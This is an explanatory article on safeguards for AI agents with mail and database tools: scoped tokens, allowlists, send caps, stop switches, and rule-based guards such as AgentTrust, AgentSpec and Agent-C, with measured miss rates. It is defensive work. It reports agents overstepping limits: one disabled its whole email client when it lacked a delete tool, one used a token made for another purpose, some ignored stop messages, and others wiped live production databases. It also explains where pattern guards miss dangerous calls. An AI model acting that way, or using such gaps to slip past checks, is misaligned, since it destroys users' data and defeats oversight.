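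The connector's maker often decides how narrow the token is. Nylas, which sells a single interface to several mail services, needs only `gmail.send` to send a message through Google, but both `Mail.Send` and `Mail.ReadWrite` to send one through Microsoft. In *Why is Mail.ReadWrite required for sending emails via Microsoft Graph API?*, Dishant suspected that Nylas creates a draft before it sends. `Mail.ReadWrite` lets a connector that only has to send mail read and delete it too. The forum post *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send* raises a similar complaint about n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. The poster wanted to send mail and found that Google's consent screen also listed reading, modifying and full access.

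### Drafts, recipients and allowlists

A draft-only connector lets the agent write a message but leaves sending to a person. On Microsoft's service, the token can enforce this limit. On Gmail, the token permits sending, and the agent can't send only because the connector has no tool for it. If another program on the same computer can use the token, that program could send email. PocketOS's agent similarly found a token that its owner had created for another purpose. Many assistants let the user choose whether the agent can send. Claude can send, reply and forward through Gmail without confirmation if the user enables this, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026).

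A strict token does not ensure that the user sends the version they read. An agent that can update drafts could change the recipient after the user checks a draft but before they press "send". A connector can prevent this by locking a draft once someone opens it for review.

An agent that lacks a tool may use other means of acting in unexpected ways. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts and unrestricted access to a command line, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so in a dispute over confidential information it disabled its whole email client instead, without properly verifying that the information was gone. The setting was deliberately permissive and the study did not measure how often such failures happen, but it suggests that limiting an agent's mail tools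 offers little protection if the agent also has unrestricted access to a command line.

A connector can also take the choice of recipient away from the model. In place of a general `send_email` tool, the shop could offer this one:

```json
{ "name": "notify_customer",
  "arguments": { "order_id": 42, "message": "Your order has shipped." } }
```

The connector looks up the customer's address in the order, and for replies it can take the address from the thread. The model has no field for entering an address, so it can't send the email to one it invented or to one an attacker supplied in a hidden instruction such as "send a copy to this address". If the model enters order 24 instead of order 42, though, the connector will look up the wrong customer's address. A reply can also go to the wrong people, because an email can name a separate reply address, which on a mailing list may belong to the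 whole list.

A recipient allowlist restricts the connector to listed addresses or domains. It suits an agent that sends a daily sales report to four managers, but is less suitable for customer service, where new customers write every day. The shop could generate the list from its `customers` table, but the list would then include both Anna Bergs, and the agent could still email the wrong one. Allowing only the company's own domain prevents the most serious leaks by keeping mail inside the company, though a salary file can still reach the wrong colleague.

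### Caps, and one example worked through

A cap limits how many messages an agent can send, or how many recipients it can send to, in a given time. In the Singapore mailing, each email had 1,000 customers on it, so about 95 emails exposed all the addresses. A cap of 50 messages an hour would still have let the agent expose 50,000 addresses in the first hour, but a cap of 50 recipients an hour would have blocked the first email.

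Suppose the web shop wants to tell its 4,000 contacts about a new returns address. An employee starts the job at 6 p.m. and goes home. The agent emails each contact separately, at 100 a minute, and finishes in 40 minutes. The connector's final report gets lost, so the agent program treats the job as failed and starts again from the top of the list. This happens after every pass until the employee returns at 8 a.m., 14 hours after the start.

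| | No cap | Cap of 50 recipients an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent in the first hour | 6,000 | 50 |
| Emails sent by 8 a.m. | 84,000 | 700 |
| Time needed to reach all 4,000 contacts once | 40 minutes | 80 hours |

Without a cap, every contact receives 21 copies. With the cap, the connector refuses every email after the fiftieth each hour, and who receives the 700 emails that get through depends on how the program handles the refusals. If it keeps its place in the list, 700 people get one copy each, but if it starts again from the top every hour, the same 50 people get 14 copies each.

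The shop can do better if the connector suspends the job and alerts the employee the first time the cap blocks an email. Only 50 emails then go out that night, all within the first half minute.

These figures assume that every copy sent to an address counts towards the cap. If the connector counted only different addresses, it could send the same 50 people thousands of emails an hour and stay within the limit. The cap would also have allowed the twelve emails in Patrick's story, which all went to one person. A limit on messages per recipient, or the key described earlier, covers that case.

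Each mailbox should have a single counter for sent emails, and the count should survive a restart. If the limit is 50 emails an hour and three agents sharing a mailbox each keep their own count, they can send 150 in total. A counter that resets on the hour allows 100 emails within a minute or two, 50 just before the reset and 50 just after, so counting over the previous 60 minutes is safer. Group addresses are harder to handle because `everyone@` may look like one recipient but reach 300 people.

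Under the cap, a legitimate mailing to all contacts would take more than three days (last row of the table), so the shop would need a separate way to send mailings, with its own review. Bee Cheng Hiang now has at least two employees check every bulk email before it goes out.

A cap doesn't limit the harm that a single message can do. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send the salary spreadsheet to Anna Berg, the accountant, and the model picks the customer of the same name. One message to one recipient is within the hourly cap of 50, and would be within a cap of 10, so the connector would send it like any shipping notice. Nobody could retrieve the spreadsheet afterwards. An allowlist for messages with attachments could refuse the address, and a draft would give the employee a chance to notice the mistake.

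Caps also help with deletions. In Yue's screenshots, one of the agent's search commands was limited to 20 messages, so a cap on the size of each request might never have taken effect. A cap on how many messages the agent could move to the trash per hour would have interrupted the loop.

### Delayed sending and the stop switch

With delayed sending, the connector holds each message for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it. Nylas stores scheduled messages on its own servers and offers an API call to delete them before they go out. With a ten-minute delay, the retry loop would queue 1,000 emails before the first one left, and a simple program that measures the queue could raise an alarm by then. For the misdirected spreadsheet, the delay helps only if the employee looks at the queue and notices the wrong address. Mail that the agent writes at night will usually go out before anyone reads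 it. Some messages can't wait, such as a login code that expires after five minutes.

A stop switch lets a user halt an agent that they notice doing harm, but Yue had no working one on her phone. Her messages went into the same conversation as the rest of the agent's input, and the agent did not act on them. Tom's Hardware reports that readers later told her OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, the plain word "stop". If they were right, "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" may have failed because they contained extra words, which few people in a hurry would think to leave out.

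A dependable switch therefore works outside the conversation. It can suspend the connector, end the agent's process or revoke the token at the mail service, and the user should be able to use it from a phone. Revoking the token also works when the computer running the agent is out of reach, though some services still accept a revoked token until it expires, often about an hour later. The switch should also empty the queue of delayed messages, because these would otherwise still go out after the agent stops.

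## Pattern-matching guards and how much they catch

A guard can enforce an hourly cap with only a count and a recipient allowlist with only an address. Dangerous database statements are harder to detect because the danger depends on the whole wording, and sometimes on facts outside it. A pattern-matching guard checks only the wording, without consulting a model or a person.

### From a tool call to a verdict

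Such a guard works in four steps. AgentTrust, the screening system that Yang released in May 2026, is a typical example.

1. The agent program passes the call to the guard before anything runs. AgentTrust stores the type of action, the tool's name, the arguments and the raw text.
2. The guard normalizes the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces, so `DROP  TABLE` and `drop table` match the same rule. AgentTrust also rewrites command-line text into plainer variants and tests each one alongside the original.
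3. The guard tests the text against its rules.
4. The guard returns a verdict: allow, warn, block or review.

Many rules use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. The expression `\bdrop\b` matches "drop" as a separate word but not the "drop" in "dropdown". Each AgentTrust rule combines an expression with the types of action it covers, a risk level and a verdict.

Several rules may match the same call. In an ordered list, the first matching rule applies, so an administrator can put an exception, such as permission to drop tables whose names end in `_tmp`, above a general rule that blocks `DROP`. AgentTrust instead applies every rule and returns the strictest verdict. A misplaced exception then can't override a stricter rule, but an administrator also can't create an exception just by adding a rule.

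"Warn" lets the action run and shows or logs a caution, which is little help if the action deletes a table. "Review" holds the action until a person decides. The agent in *AskDB* (2025), which lets people work with databases in plain language, uses a form of review by making the user confirm `TRUNCATE` and `DROP` twice.

### When no rule matches

*AGENTNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a JPMorganChase system that turns plain-language questions into SQL. The system should only answer questions, so its guard refuses nine kinds of statement: `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `MERGE`, `CREATE`, `ALTER`, `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` and `REPLACE`.

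This is a denylist, so any command not on the list will run. `GRANT`, which gives an account new permissions, is not among the nine. Lists also go out of date. PostgreSQL added `MERGE` in 2022, and a PostgreSQL denylist written before then would probably lack it.

A listed word can also have a harmless use. `REPLACE` is a command in some databases, but it is also a common text function:

```sql
SELECT REPLACE(phone, ' ', '') FROM customers;
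```

This query only displays phone numbers without spaces, but a guard that searches for the bare word would refuse it. Bogdanov and colleagues' system already parses each query to check that it is valid SQL, and a parser can distinguish the two uses.

An allowlist refuses anything that isn't on it. For a system that only answers questions, the list could contain only `SELECT`, and it would refuse `GRANT` even if nobody had thought to forbid it. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) instead makes the database connection read-only, so the database itself rejects writes. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (2026) combines a list of forbidden operations with an allowlist of tables.

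*GRID* (2026) applies an allowlist while the model is writing. At each step, software removes every continuation that the permitted grammar rules out. If a role may only run `SELECT` queries, the model can't produce a `DELETE` for it. This requires control over the model's output at every step, which a company has if it runs the model itself.

Allowlists suit agents with narrow jobs. An agent that maintains the shop's database needs many kinds of statement, and an allowlist interrupts its work by blocking any that the list's author didn't foresee. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that similarly stops any tool whose effect it can't model, such as a general command line. In one set of tests, 13% of the calls it stopped were to such tools, and some of those calls may have been harmless.

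A guard can also break down by crashing, timing out or receiving a statement that it can't parse. It fails open if the call then runs, and fails closed if the call is refused. AgentTrust by default allows a call that matches no rule, but it returns "review" if its own software fails. Yang wrote 13 automated tests to keep these and related behaviours from changing by accident.

If the guard fails closed, the agent stops working whenever the guard does. The shop might accept that for deletions but still want its agent to look up orders. It could let reads fail open and writes fail closed, provided the tools have separate names such as `get_order` and `update_order_status`. This doesn't work with a general `execute_sql` tool, because a guard that can't parse a statement can't classify it as a read or a write.

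### Eight calls and five rules

Suppose the shop's developer writes a denylist with these five rules, which ignore capital letters:

1. Block any text containing the word `DROP`.
2. Block any text containing the word `TRUNCATE`.
3. Block any text containing the word `ALTER`.
4. Block any text containing `DELETE` but not `WHERE`.
5. Block any text containing `UPDATE` but not `WHERE`.

These rules are realistic. *Soteria* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents, has very similar rules for `DROP`, `TRUNCATE`, `DELETE` and `UPDATE`, and also checks them by searching the query for words.

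The agent then makes eight calls, seven in SQL and one on the command line. The last two columns compare the rules as written with the same rules applied by a parser.

| Call | Safe? | Word search | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'paid';` | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| `UPDATE orders SET status = 'shipped' WHERE id = 42;` | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| `SELECT * FROM order_items WHERE product LIKE '%lemon drop%';` | Yes | **Blocked** | Allowed |
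| `DROP TABLE report_tmp;` (a table the agent made a minute ago) | Yes | **Blocked** | **Blocked** |
| `DELETE FROM orders;` | No | Blocked | Blocked |
| `UPDATE orders SET address = (SELECT address FROM customers WHERE customers.id = orders.customer_id);` | No | **Allowed** | Blocked |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status <> 'shipped';` | No | **Allowed** | **Allowed** |
| `prisma migrate reset` | No | **Allowed** | **Allowed** |

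Bold marks the errors. The word search misses three of the four dangerous calls (a 75% false negative rate) and raises two false alarms (a 50% false positive rate). Using a parser lowers these rates to 50% and 25%.

 The eight calls illustrate different kinds of error, so the percentages don't estimate how often a real guard fails.

The missed `UPDATE` is an easy mistake to make. An employee asks the agent to copy Anna Berg's new address onto her open order. The agent's statement contains `WHERE`, which satisfies the fifth rule, but that condition belongs to the inner query that looks up each customer's address. The outer `UPDATE` has no condition, so it overwrites the address on every order and erases the record of where last year's parcels went.

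A parser divides the statement into its grammatical parts and arranges them in a syntax tree:

```
UPDATE
  table: orders
  set:   address =
           SELECT address
             from:  customers
             where: customers.id = orders.customer_id
  where: (none)
```

The rule can now test whether the `UPDATE` itself has a condition. It also allows the search for lemon drops, because the tree records "lemon drop" as a text value inside a `SELECT`.

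Three errors remain. The command that deletes unshipped orders has a condition in the right place, but the tree doesn't show that the condition also matches paid orders. `prisma migrate reset` is not SQL, so a SQL parser can't analyse it. The developer could add it to the denylist, but would then also need to add `prisma db push`, `terraform destroy` and every script that runs one of them under another name. The temporary table is easier to handle because the tree contains its name. A rule could exempt names ending in `_tmp`, if everyone in the company follows that convention.

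Database engines also use different dialects of SQL, so a parser built for one may reject a valid statement in another. *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (2026) addresses this by having a language model divide the query into parts. One use of the method is linting, an automatic search for poor coding practices, and a check for missing conditions would be similar. In a guard, though, an error by the model could produce the wrong tree, and the guard would apply its rules to that tree.

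### Rules on arguments and on the order of calls

A guard does not need to parse SQL when the agent uses a narrow tool such as `update_order_status`, because each value arrives in a named field that a rule can test directly. For example, a rule in *Soteria* requires the price of a new product to be positive.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, and the agent must get confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member, since the user may know more than one Bob. The shop could write a similar rule for its salary spreadsheet:

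```
rule @confirm_attachment
trigger send_email
check has_attachment
      !is_to_employee
enforce user_inspection
end
```

If the model picks Anna Berg the customer instead of Anna Berg the accountant, the guard holds the email for the employee to review. It could instead stop the agent, run a substitute action or have a model re-examine the plan.

Someone still has to program conditions such as `is_to_employee`. Wang and colleagues also define `is_destructive_cmd`, which tests whether a command is destructive, so the problem of listing destructive commands remains. The rules check only the call, so they don't cover what a database trigger writes afterwards.

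In tests on code-writing agents, AgentSpec rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules, which identified 87% of risky code but only 71% of the hazards in tests with agents that control a robot or similar body.

Some mistakes show up only in the sequence of calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a customer asks to return a camera. The agent looks up the order with a well-formed call and reveals the details without first confirming who the customer is.

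Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call and its result. One rule lets the agent look up an order only after it has successfully found the user by email, and only if that user owns the order. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C translates the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver to check whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different call.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Conformance to the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. Task completion also rose slightly, from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. With open models, average conformance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C.

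The perfect scores show that Agent-C enforces the rules it has, but those rules can be incomplete. Under the shop's policy, refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The rule that Kamath and colleagues print for this policy accepts any payment identifier containing "gift_card". It doesn't check whether the card belongs to the customer, so the refund tool would have to do that.

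AI agents in customer service often seem to take steps in the wrong order. In similar simulations, *LEANGUARD* stopped 411 tool calls for breaking rules about order, mostly because the agent had not yet identified the customer or read the record it was about to use. It stopped another 313 for breaking outright prohibitions, such as the airline's limits on cancellations. Some of the stopped calls may have been harmless.

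Rules that require a strict sequence of tools can cause many false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested one such rule, which caught all 50 cases in which an agent had used the wrong tool and raised no alarms on clean test runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's eight other rules had passed. Agents can often reach a correct result by another route, so many of those 27 were probably fine. A narrower rule, such as one that requires an identity check before any order lookup, leaves the agent more freedom.

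### The AgentTrust tests

Yang measured both error rates for AgentTrust and several other guards. Each test scenario is a single action with a label for the correct verdict. The first set has 300 scenarios, of which 133 are labelled ALLOW, 38 WARN and 129 BLOCK. The second has 630, of which 188 are labelled ALLOW, 98 WARN and 344 BLOCK.

Yang counts a miss when a guard allows an action labelled BLOCK or only warns about it. A false positive is any verdict other than "allow", including a warning, on an action labelled ALLOW. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the 300 scenarios and the second is for the 630.

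| Guard | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 regular expressions | 0% / 0% | 88.4% / 85.2% | 49.3% / 37.9% | 0.05 / 0.03 ms |
| AgentTrust, 170 rules | 2.3% / 2.1% | 5.4% / 6.4% | 95.0% / 95.4% | 1.72 / 2.04 ms |
| AgentTrust with a model as judge | 9.0% / 4.8% | 0.8% / 0.3% | 88.0% / 90.5% | 1,461 / 8.6 ms |
| DeepSeek-V3, a language model, alone | 7.5% / 3.2% | 2.3% / 1.7% | 82.3% / 85.1% | 1,345 / 1,271 ms |
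| NeMo Guardrails | 96.2% / 98.4% | 0% / 0% | 44.7% / 55.1% | 3,558 / 4,315 ms |

The 50 regular expressions never flagged a safe action, but they missed 114 of the 129 dangerous ones in the first set and 293 of the 344 in the second. AgentTrust's 170 rules missed 7 in the first set and 22 in the second.

Some of that improvement came from normalization. Without it, AgentTrust's false negative rate on the 630 scenarios rises from 6.4% to 15.7%. Most of the improvement came from having more and broader rules. On the first set, accuracy was 44.3% for an early version with 22 rules and 94.0% for one with 68, but going from 86 rules to 170 brought no further gain. AgentTrust also looks for dangerous sequences of actions, but this had no effect on the results because every scenario is a single action.

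In the version with a judge, DeepSeek-V3 reviews every action that the rules don't block, and the stricter verdict applies. This cut the misses to one in each set, but false positives rose from 3 to 12 in the first set and from 4 to 9 in the second. The median time for the second set is short because the rules blocked more than half of the actions without calling the model.

Accuracy fell when Yang added the judge. Yang attributes this to safe actions outnumbering dangerous ones, but the second set has far more dangerous actions than safe ones. In that set, the judge removed 21 misses and added only 5 false positives, which should have raised accuracy. The extra errors must therefore involve actions labelled WARN, which neither error rate includes, or actions labelled BLOCK that the guard sent for review. A company that compared only the accuracy figures would reject the version that misses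 the fewest dangerous actions.

Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails is a framework for chatbots. Yang adapted its check on user messages to judge actions, and it flagged almost all of them. The check used DeepSeek-V3, which flagged only 7.5% of safe actions in the first set when used alone, so the set-up must have caused the excess flags. Yang also planned to test Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, but couldn't reach the service that hosts it.

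These results probably overstate how well AgentTrust works. Yang, the sole author, labeled the first set and used it to develop the rules. When a scenario in the second set revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang discloses this and doesn't claim to have written the rules without seeing these cases.

The error rates also don't transfer directly to databases or email, because the scenarios mostly involve shell commands, files, networks, credentials and system settings. Deleting a computer's system files is wrong almost everywhere, so a fixed pattern can catch it, but whether `DELETE FROM report_tmp` is wrong depends on what the table contains and whether anyone still needs it.

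### The same rules on new actions

In June, Yang tested the same 170 rules on 189 new actions. A second person labelled the actions without seeing the first labels, and the two sets of labels largely agreed. The rules gave the right verdict on only 48.1% of the actions, with a false negative rate of 52.9% and a false positive rate of 22.4%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, 20 of them dangerous, the guard would miss about one dangerous call and flag about 23 safe ones at the rates from the first set in May. At the June rates, it would miss about 11 and flag about 220. Yang deliberately included many hard cases in the June set, so the guard might do better on everyday calls. But the June set is the better guide to how the rules perform on actions that nobody used to improve them.

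Accuracy was lowest for database actions, with 29% of verdicts correct. Yang then wrote more rules, which raised overall accuracy to 56% but left the database figure at 29%. Yang concludes that rules can handle threats with a fixed signature but not those that depend on intent. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief may read a stored password with the same command, so no rule that looks only at the command can allow one and block the other.

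That argument is sound when the two commands are identical. The database figure is weaker support for it, because the additional rules were for cloud services and build systems, and there was little reason to expect them to help with databases. Better database rules might have helped. In the eight-call example, parsing corrected two of the five errors without any new rules.

Someone also has to keep the rules up to date. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* that fixed rules cope poorly with new risks, so they have models write new guard programs as risks appear. For two of the models they tested, the model that assessed these programs found security weaknesses in more than 20% of them before an automated audit. Model-written rules therefore need checking before use.

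### Speed, predictability and records

Pattern matching is fast. Over 200 agent calls, AgentTrust's rules would add about a third of a second in total, based on the median time from the first set. Asking DeepSeek-V3 about each call would add about four and a half minutes.

A pattern-matching guard is also predictable, because the same rules always give the same text the same verdict. The shop's developer can rerun the eight calls after every change and see which verdicts differ. Yang notes that DeepSeek's service doesn't guarantee identical answers even with the model's randomness turned off. A regular expression also can't follow an instruction hidden in a customer's email, as a model might.

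When a rule blocks a call, the log can record which rule it was. If a harmful call gets through, the developer can run it again and find out whether a rule was missing or badly written. *GRID* keeps a more detailed, replayable record of what the grammar permitted at each step of the model's output.

Yang's 50 regular expressions stopped 15 of the 129 dangerous actions in the first set and 51 of the 344 in the second. They ran in a fraction of a millisecond and flagged no safe actions. A short denylist like this is fast enough to run in front of any other guard, but it would be a poor choice as the only one.

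## What the text of a command does not show

Better rules would catch many of the dangerous actions that a short denylist misses, including most of the 88.4% that Yang's 50 regular expressions let through. The guard misses others even though it parses the command correctly, because the fact that makes the command dangerous is in the database, in a configuration file or known only to a person.

### Effects stored in the database

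Café Linden, a regular customer of the web shop, has closed. An employee asks the agent to remove it from the customer list, and the agent writes:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 310;
```

A parser finds nothing wrong here. The statement names one table and has a condition, and the condition matches exactly one row. But years ago a developer created the `orders` table like this:

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders (
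  id          integer PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id integer REFERENCES customers (id) ON DELETE CASCADE,
  status      text
);
```

`REFERENCES` ties each order to a customer, and `ON DELETE CASCADE` makes the database delete the orders along with the customer. The café placed 1,200 orders, which the shop still needs for its accounts. If each order contains 2.5 products on average and `order_items` has the same rule, the database deletes 1 customer, 1,200 orders and 3,000 order items, a total of 4,201 rows. PostgreSQL then reports `DELETE 1`, because its count covers only the table named in the statement.

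With a different rule on `customer_id`, the same statement would have had a different effect:

| Rule | Effect of deleting customer 310 |
|---|---|
| None specified | The database refuses, because orders still refer to the customer |
| `ON DELETE SET NULL` | The customer disappears, and 1,200 orders remain without a customer |
| `ON DELETE CASCADE` | The customer, the orders and their items all disappear |

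Triggers add further effects. Suppose another developer wrote a trigger that queues a cancellation notice whenever someone deletes an order. PostgreSQL runs triggers on rows that a cascade removes, so the closed café would get 1,200 emails. MySQL has traditionally skipped triggers in a cascade, so the café would get none. A trigger can also interfere with the requested change itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that the change may be missing afterwards, or the stored value may differ from the one in the call.

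Even a query that starts with `SELECT` can write data if it calls a function:

```sql
SELECT monthly_report('2026-09');
```

A function whose name suggests a report may also move the month's orders to an archive table after adding them up. PostgreSQL lets a function's author declare whether it may change data, and the default is that it may. A guard could refuse every function not declared to leave data unchanged, but that would also block PostgreSQL's own harmless random-number function.

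Matching patterns in the statement cannot distinguish the three rules, because the text is the same under all of them. The missing facts are fairly easy to get. PostgreSQL and MySQL list foreign keys and triggers in system tables, so a guard can look up the cascade and count the café's orders before it allows the deletion. Functions take more work, because the guard would have to analyse the function's code and any other functions it calls.

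### Effects that another program decides

The command `prisma migrate deploy` applies all pending migrations, which are SQL files that change a database's structure. The command looks the same whether the next file adds an index or drops the `customers` table. At DataTalks.Club, the effect of `terraform destroy` depended on a state file, and at PocketOS, the deletion request identified its volume only by an ID.

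One response is to list the dangerous commands by name. In August 2025, Prisma (2025) added a check to its own tool that detects when Claude Code, Cursor, Replit or another common agent is running it, and stops `prisma migrate reset --force` until the user consents. On 17 July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended the check to `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`, another command that can delete data. Prisma took almost eleven months to add this second command for its own tool, and an outsider who maintains a denylist for several tools would probably do worse.

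A better approach is to have the program list its changes before it makes them. Prisma's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how version 8 of the company's tool labels every planned operation as additive, widening, data or destructive. A guard can rely on a very simple pattern that matches the word "destructive", because the label comes from the program that will make the change rather than from the command. `terraform plan` gives a similar preview, but a request to a hosting company's API often has none.

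### The Supabase database that Prisma emptied

Eleven days after Prisma extended its check, an agent emptied a live database with a command whose name suggests it only compares things. The circumstances are known only from the developer's post on Reddit. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account in Russian, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) has a short summary.

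The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website and connected Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, directly to the site's live Supabase database. They let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address as the `--shadow-database-url`.

Prisma's reference page describes `migrate diff` as comparing two database structures and printing the steps that would turn one into the other. The danger comes from how the tool makes this comparison:

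1. One side of the comparison can be a project's folder of past migrations. To find out what structure those files produce, Prisma runs them all in a scratch database, called the shadow database.
2. Prisma normally creates the shadow database and deletes it afterwards. Some hosting companies don't allow this, so the developer has to set one up and supply its address.
3. Prisma resets a shadow database supplied in this way before it runs the migrations, and it doesn't ask first.

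Prisma's documentation warns against using the main database's address for the shadow database, because this "might delete all the data in your database". It describes the reset under a different command, `migrate dev`, but states that `migrate diff` also needs a shadow database when it compares against a migrations folder. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a second developer, azarapersi, who used the hosting company Railway, describes running `migrate diff` with the same wrong address and losing every table of a live business database. The developer had no backups, and Railway's automated reply said it could not restore the data. The post doesn't mention an agent.

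The reset affected all 22 tables in the Supabase database. The site lost its user records, reviews and likes, nearly 130 entries about software tools, and 21 comparison set-ups. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared because the migrations folder was out of date and did not include them. This makes the developer's account more believable, since it is what would happen if Prisma emptied the database and rebuilt it from old files. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

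None of the five rules in the earlier denylist would have matched this command. An allowlist of read-only commands might well have included it, because comparing two structures sounds like reading. Prisma's page on the command doesn't mention the consent check that the company built for resets.

### The wrong target

The agent's command would have been harmless if its target had been an empty scratch database. It would also have been harmless in much routine staging work, where developers empty and refill tables all the time.

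A rule could refuse any `migrate diff` command that contains the production address. This would have blocked the command at Supabase because the address was in it. But version 7 of Prisma removed the `--shadow-database-url` option, and the address now goes in a configuration file. The rule would miss the same mistake in that version because the address would not be in the command.

Vendors of coding agents acknowledge this kind of weakness. Anthropic warns in the documentation for Claude Code that rules that try to constrain a command's arguments are fragile. Even a single space can change what a rule covers. `ls *` covers only the command that lists files, but `ls*` also covers an unrelated program called `lsof`. Google has warned in *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)*, part of the documentation for its agent Gemini CLI, that the agent's list of blocked commands relies on simple text matching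 and is not a security mechanism. Google recommended listing the permitted commands instead.

Often the command does not contain the database's address. Many projects keep it in a file called `.env`, which programs read when they start. Madden describes a developer who asked an agent to change one field and lost 87 tables because `.env` pointed to the production database. The AI Incident Database lists a report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted an engineer's production database during what was supposed to be local testing.

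So the guard has to find out which database the command will reach. It can read the configuration file, or connect to the database and look for a label the shop has put there, such as a one-row table containing the word "production". The database's name may not be enough, because hosting companies often give every database the same default name.

Prisma 8 instead checks a marker in each database that records the version of its structure. A migration runs only if the marker shows the version the migration was written for. Staging and production often have the same structure, since staging is meant to resemble production, and then the marker would match on both. Madden's claim that this check stops a migration whenever `.env` or the connection address is wrong therefore seems too strong.

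### A condition that matches every row

A guard may know the right database and every cascade rule and still not know how many rows a statement will change. Suppose an employee asks the agent to remove abandoned orders, meaning those that nobody paid for:

```sql
DELETE FROM orders WHERE paid_at IS NULL;
```

This is a sensible condition, but the developer added the `paid_at` column only this morning and hasn't filled it in yet. It is empty in all 52,000 orders, so the statement deletes them all. A week later, with the payment dates in place, the same statement might correctly delete 300 abandoned orders.

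A better pattern can't help, because both versions of the statement have the same wording. Prisma 8 can reject a `DELETE` or `UPDATE` that has no condition, but this one has a condition, so it would pass. It also offers budgets, which stop a query that exceeds a set number of rows or a set time (10,000 rows and one second in Madden's example). Madden describes budgets as stopping queries "mid-stream", which suits a query that returns many rows, but a `DELETE` usually returns only a total at the end. For deletions, it is safer to count the matching rows first or to hold the transaction open until someone has checked the total.

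The shop then has to choose a limit. A limit of 1,000 rows would stop the deletion of 52,000 orders, but it would also stop an employee who means to archive 8,000 old ones. It would let through a mistaken deletion of 400 orders that business customers will pay for by invoice, and the deletion of Café Linden, which matches only one row in `customers`. Comparing the count with the number the employee expects works better than a fixed limit. If the employee expects about 300 abandoned orders and the count is 52,000, something is wrong.

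### Harmless steps that add up

Some losses result from several steps that are each routine. Suppose the shop's hosting company makes a snapshot every night and deletes it after seven days.

1. On Monday, the agent pauses the nightly snapshots so that a large import runs faster. The import finishes, but nobody turns the snapshots back on.
2. Over the next week, the hosting company deletes the existing snapshots one by one, as it always does.
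3. On Tuesday of the following week, a developer asks the agent to drop the `phone` column, which the website no longer uses. On Wednesday the delivery company asks for the phone numbers.

Dropping the column would normally be reversible, but a command that the agent had run eight days earlier, through a different connector, made it irreversible.

Repeating one step can also do harm. If the shop promises Anna Berg 10% off order 42, the agent might run this:

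```sql
UPDATE order_items SET price = price * 0.9 WHERE order_id = 42;
```

If the response is lost and the agent program retries twice, she gets 27.1% off. The second and third statements are identical to the first, so a guard that examines each call separately has no basis for treating them differently.

Rules can cover some of these cases if the guard keeps a record of earlier calls, as Agent-C does. Yang notes that most guards in use check one call at a time. AgentTrust adds seven patterns for dangerous sequences, including data theft and data destruction. Yang modelled these patterns on the steps of known attacks, though, and an accident like the missing snapshots may not resemble one. AgentTrust also keeps each session's history in memory, so it would probably have lost Monday's command by the following week.

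The guard could handle the dropped column without the history, by asking the hosting company whether a recent snapshot exists and refusing the change if there is none. This would also catch snapshots that had failed for a reason nobody foresaw. For the repeated discount, the guard does need a record, such as a key for each intended change, like the one described earlier for emails.

### What an email discloses

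An email connector receives the whole message, so a guard there can check all of its text. Suppose the shop's guard holds any email that contains "confidential", "salary", "password" or "bank account". The agent then writes three emails:

| Email | Verdict | Was it authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| To an employee: "Your salary will arrive on 25 October." | Held | Yes |
| To another café: "Café Linden paid 11.40 a box, so we can't go lower." | Sent | No |
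| To the auditor: "Here is the customer list you asked for." | Sent | It depends |

In the second email, the agent was only trying to explain the shop's pricing, but it revealed one customer's price to another without using any word that a list would plausibly include. The third email is fine while the auditor works for the shop, but if the contract ended in June, the same sentence sent to the same address discloses personal data to an outsider.

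Patterns can detect information with a fixed format. A payment card number, for instance, contains a check digit, so software can distinguish it from most other long numbers. But a correct match doesn't show whether the message is authorised. An email containing a customer's bank account number may be authorised because the customer is waiting for a refund and asked the shop to confirm which account it will use.

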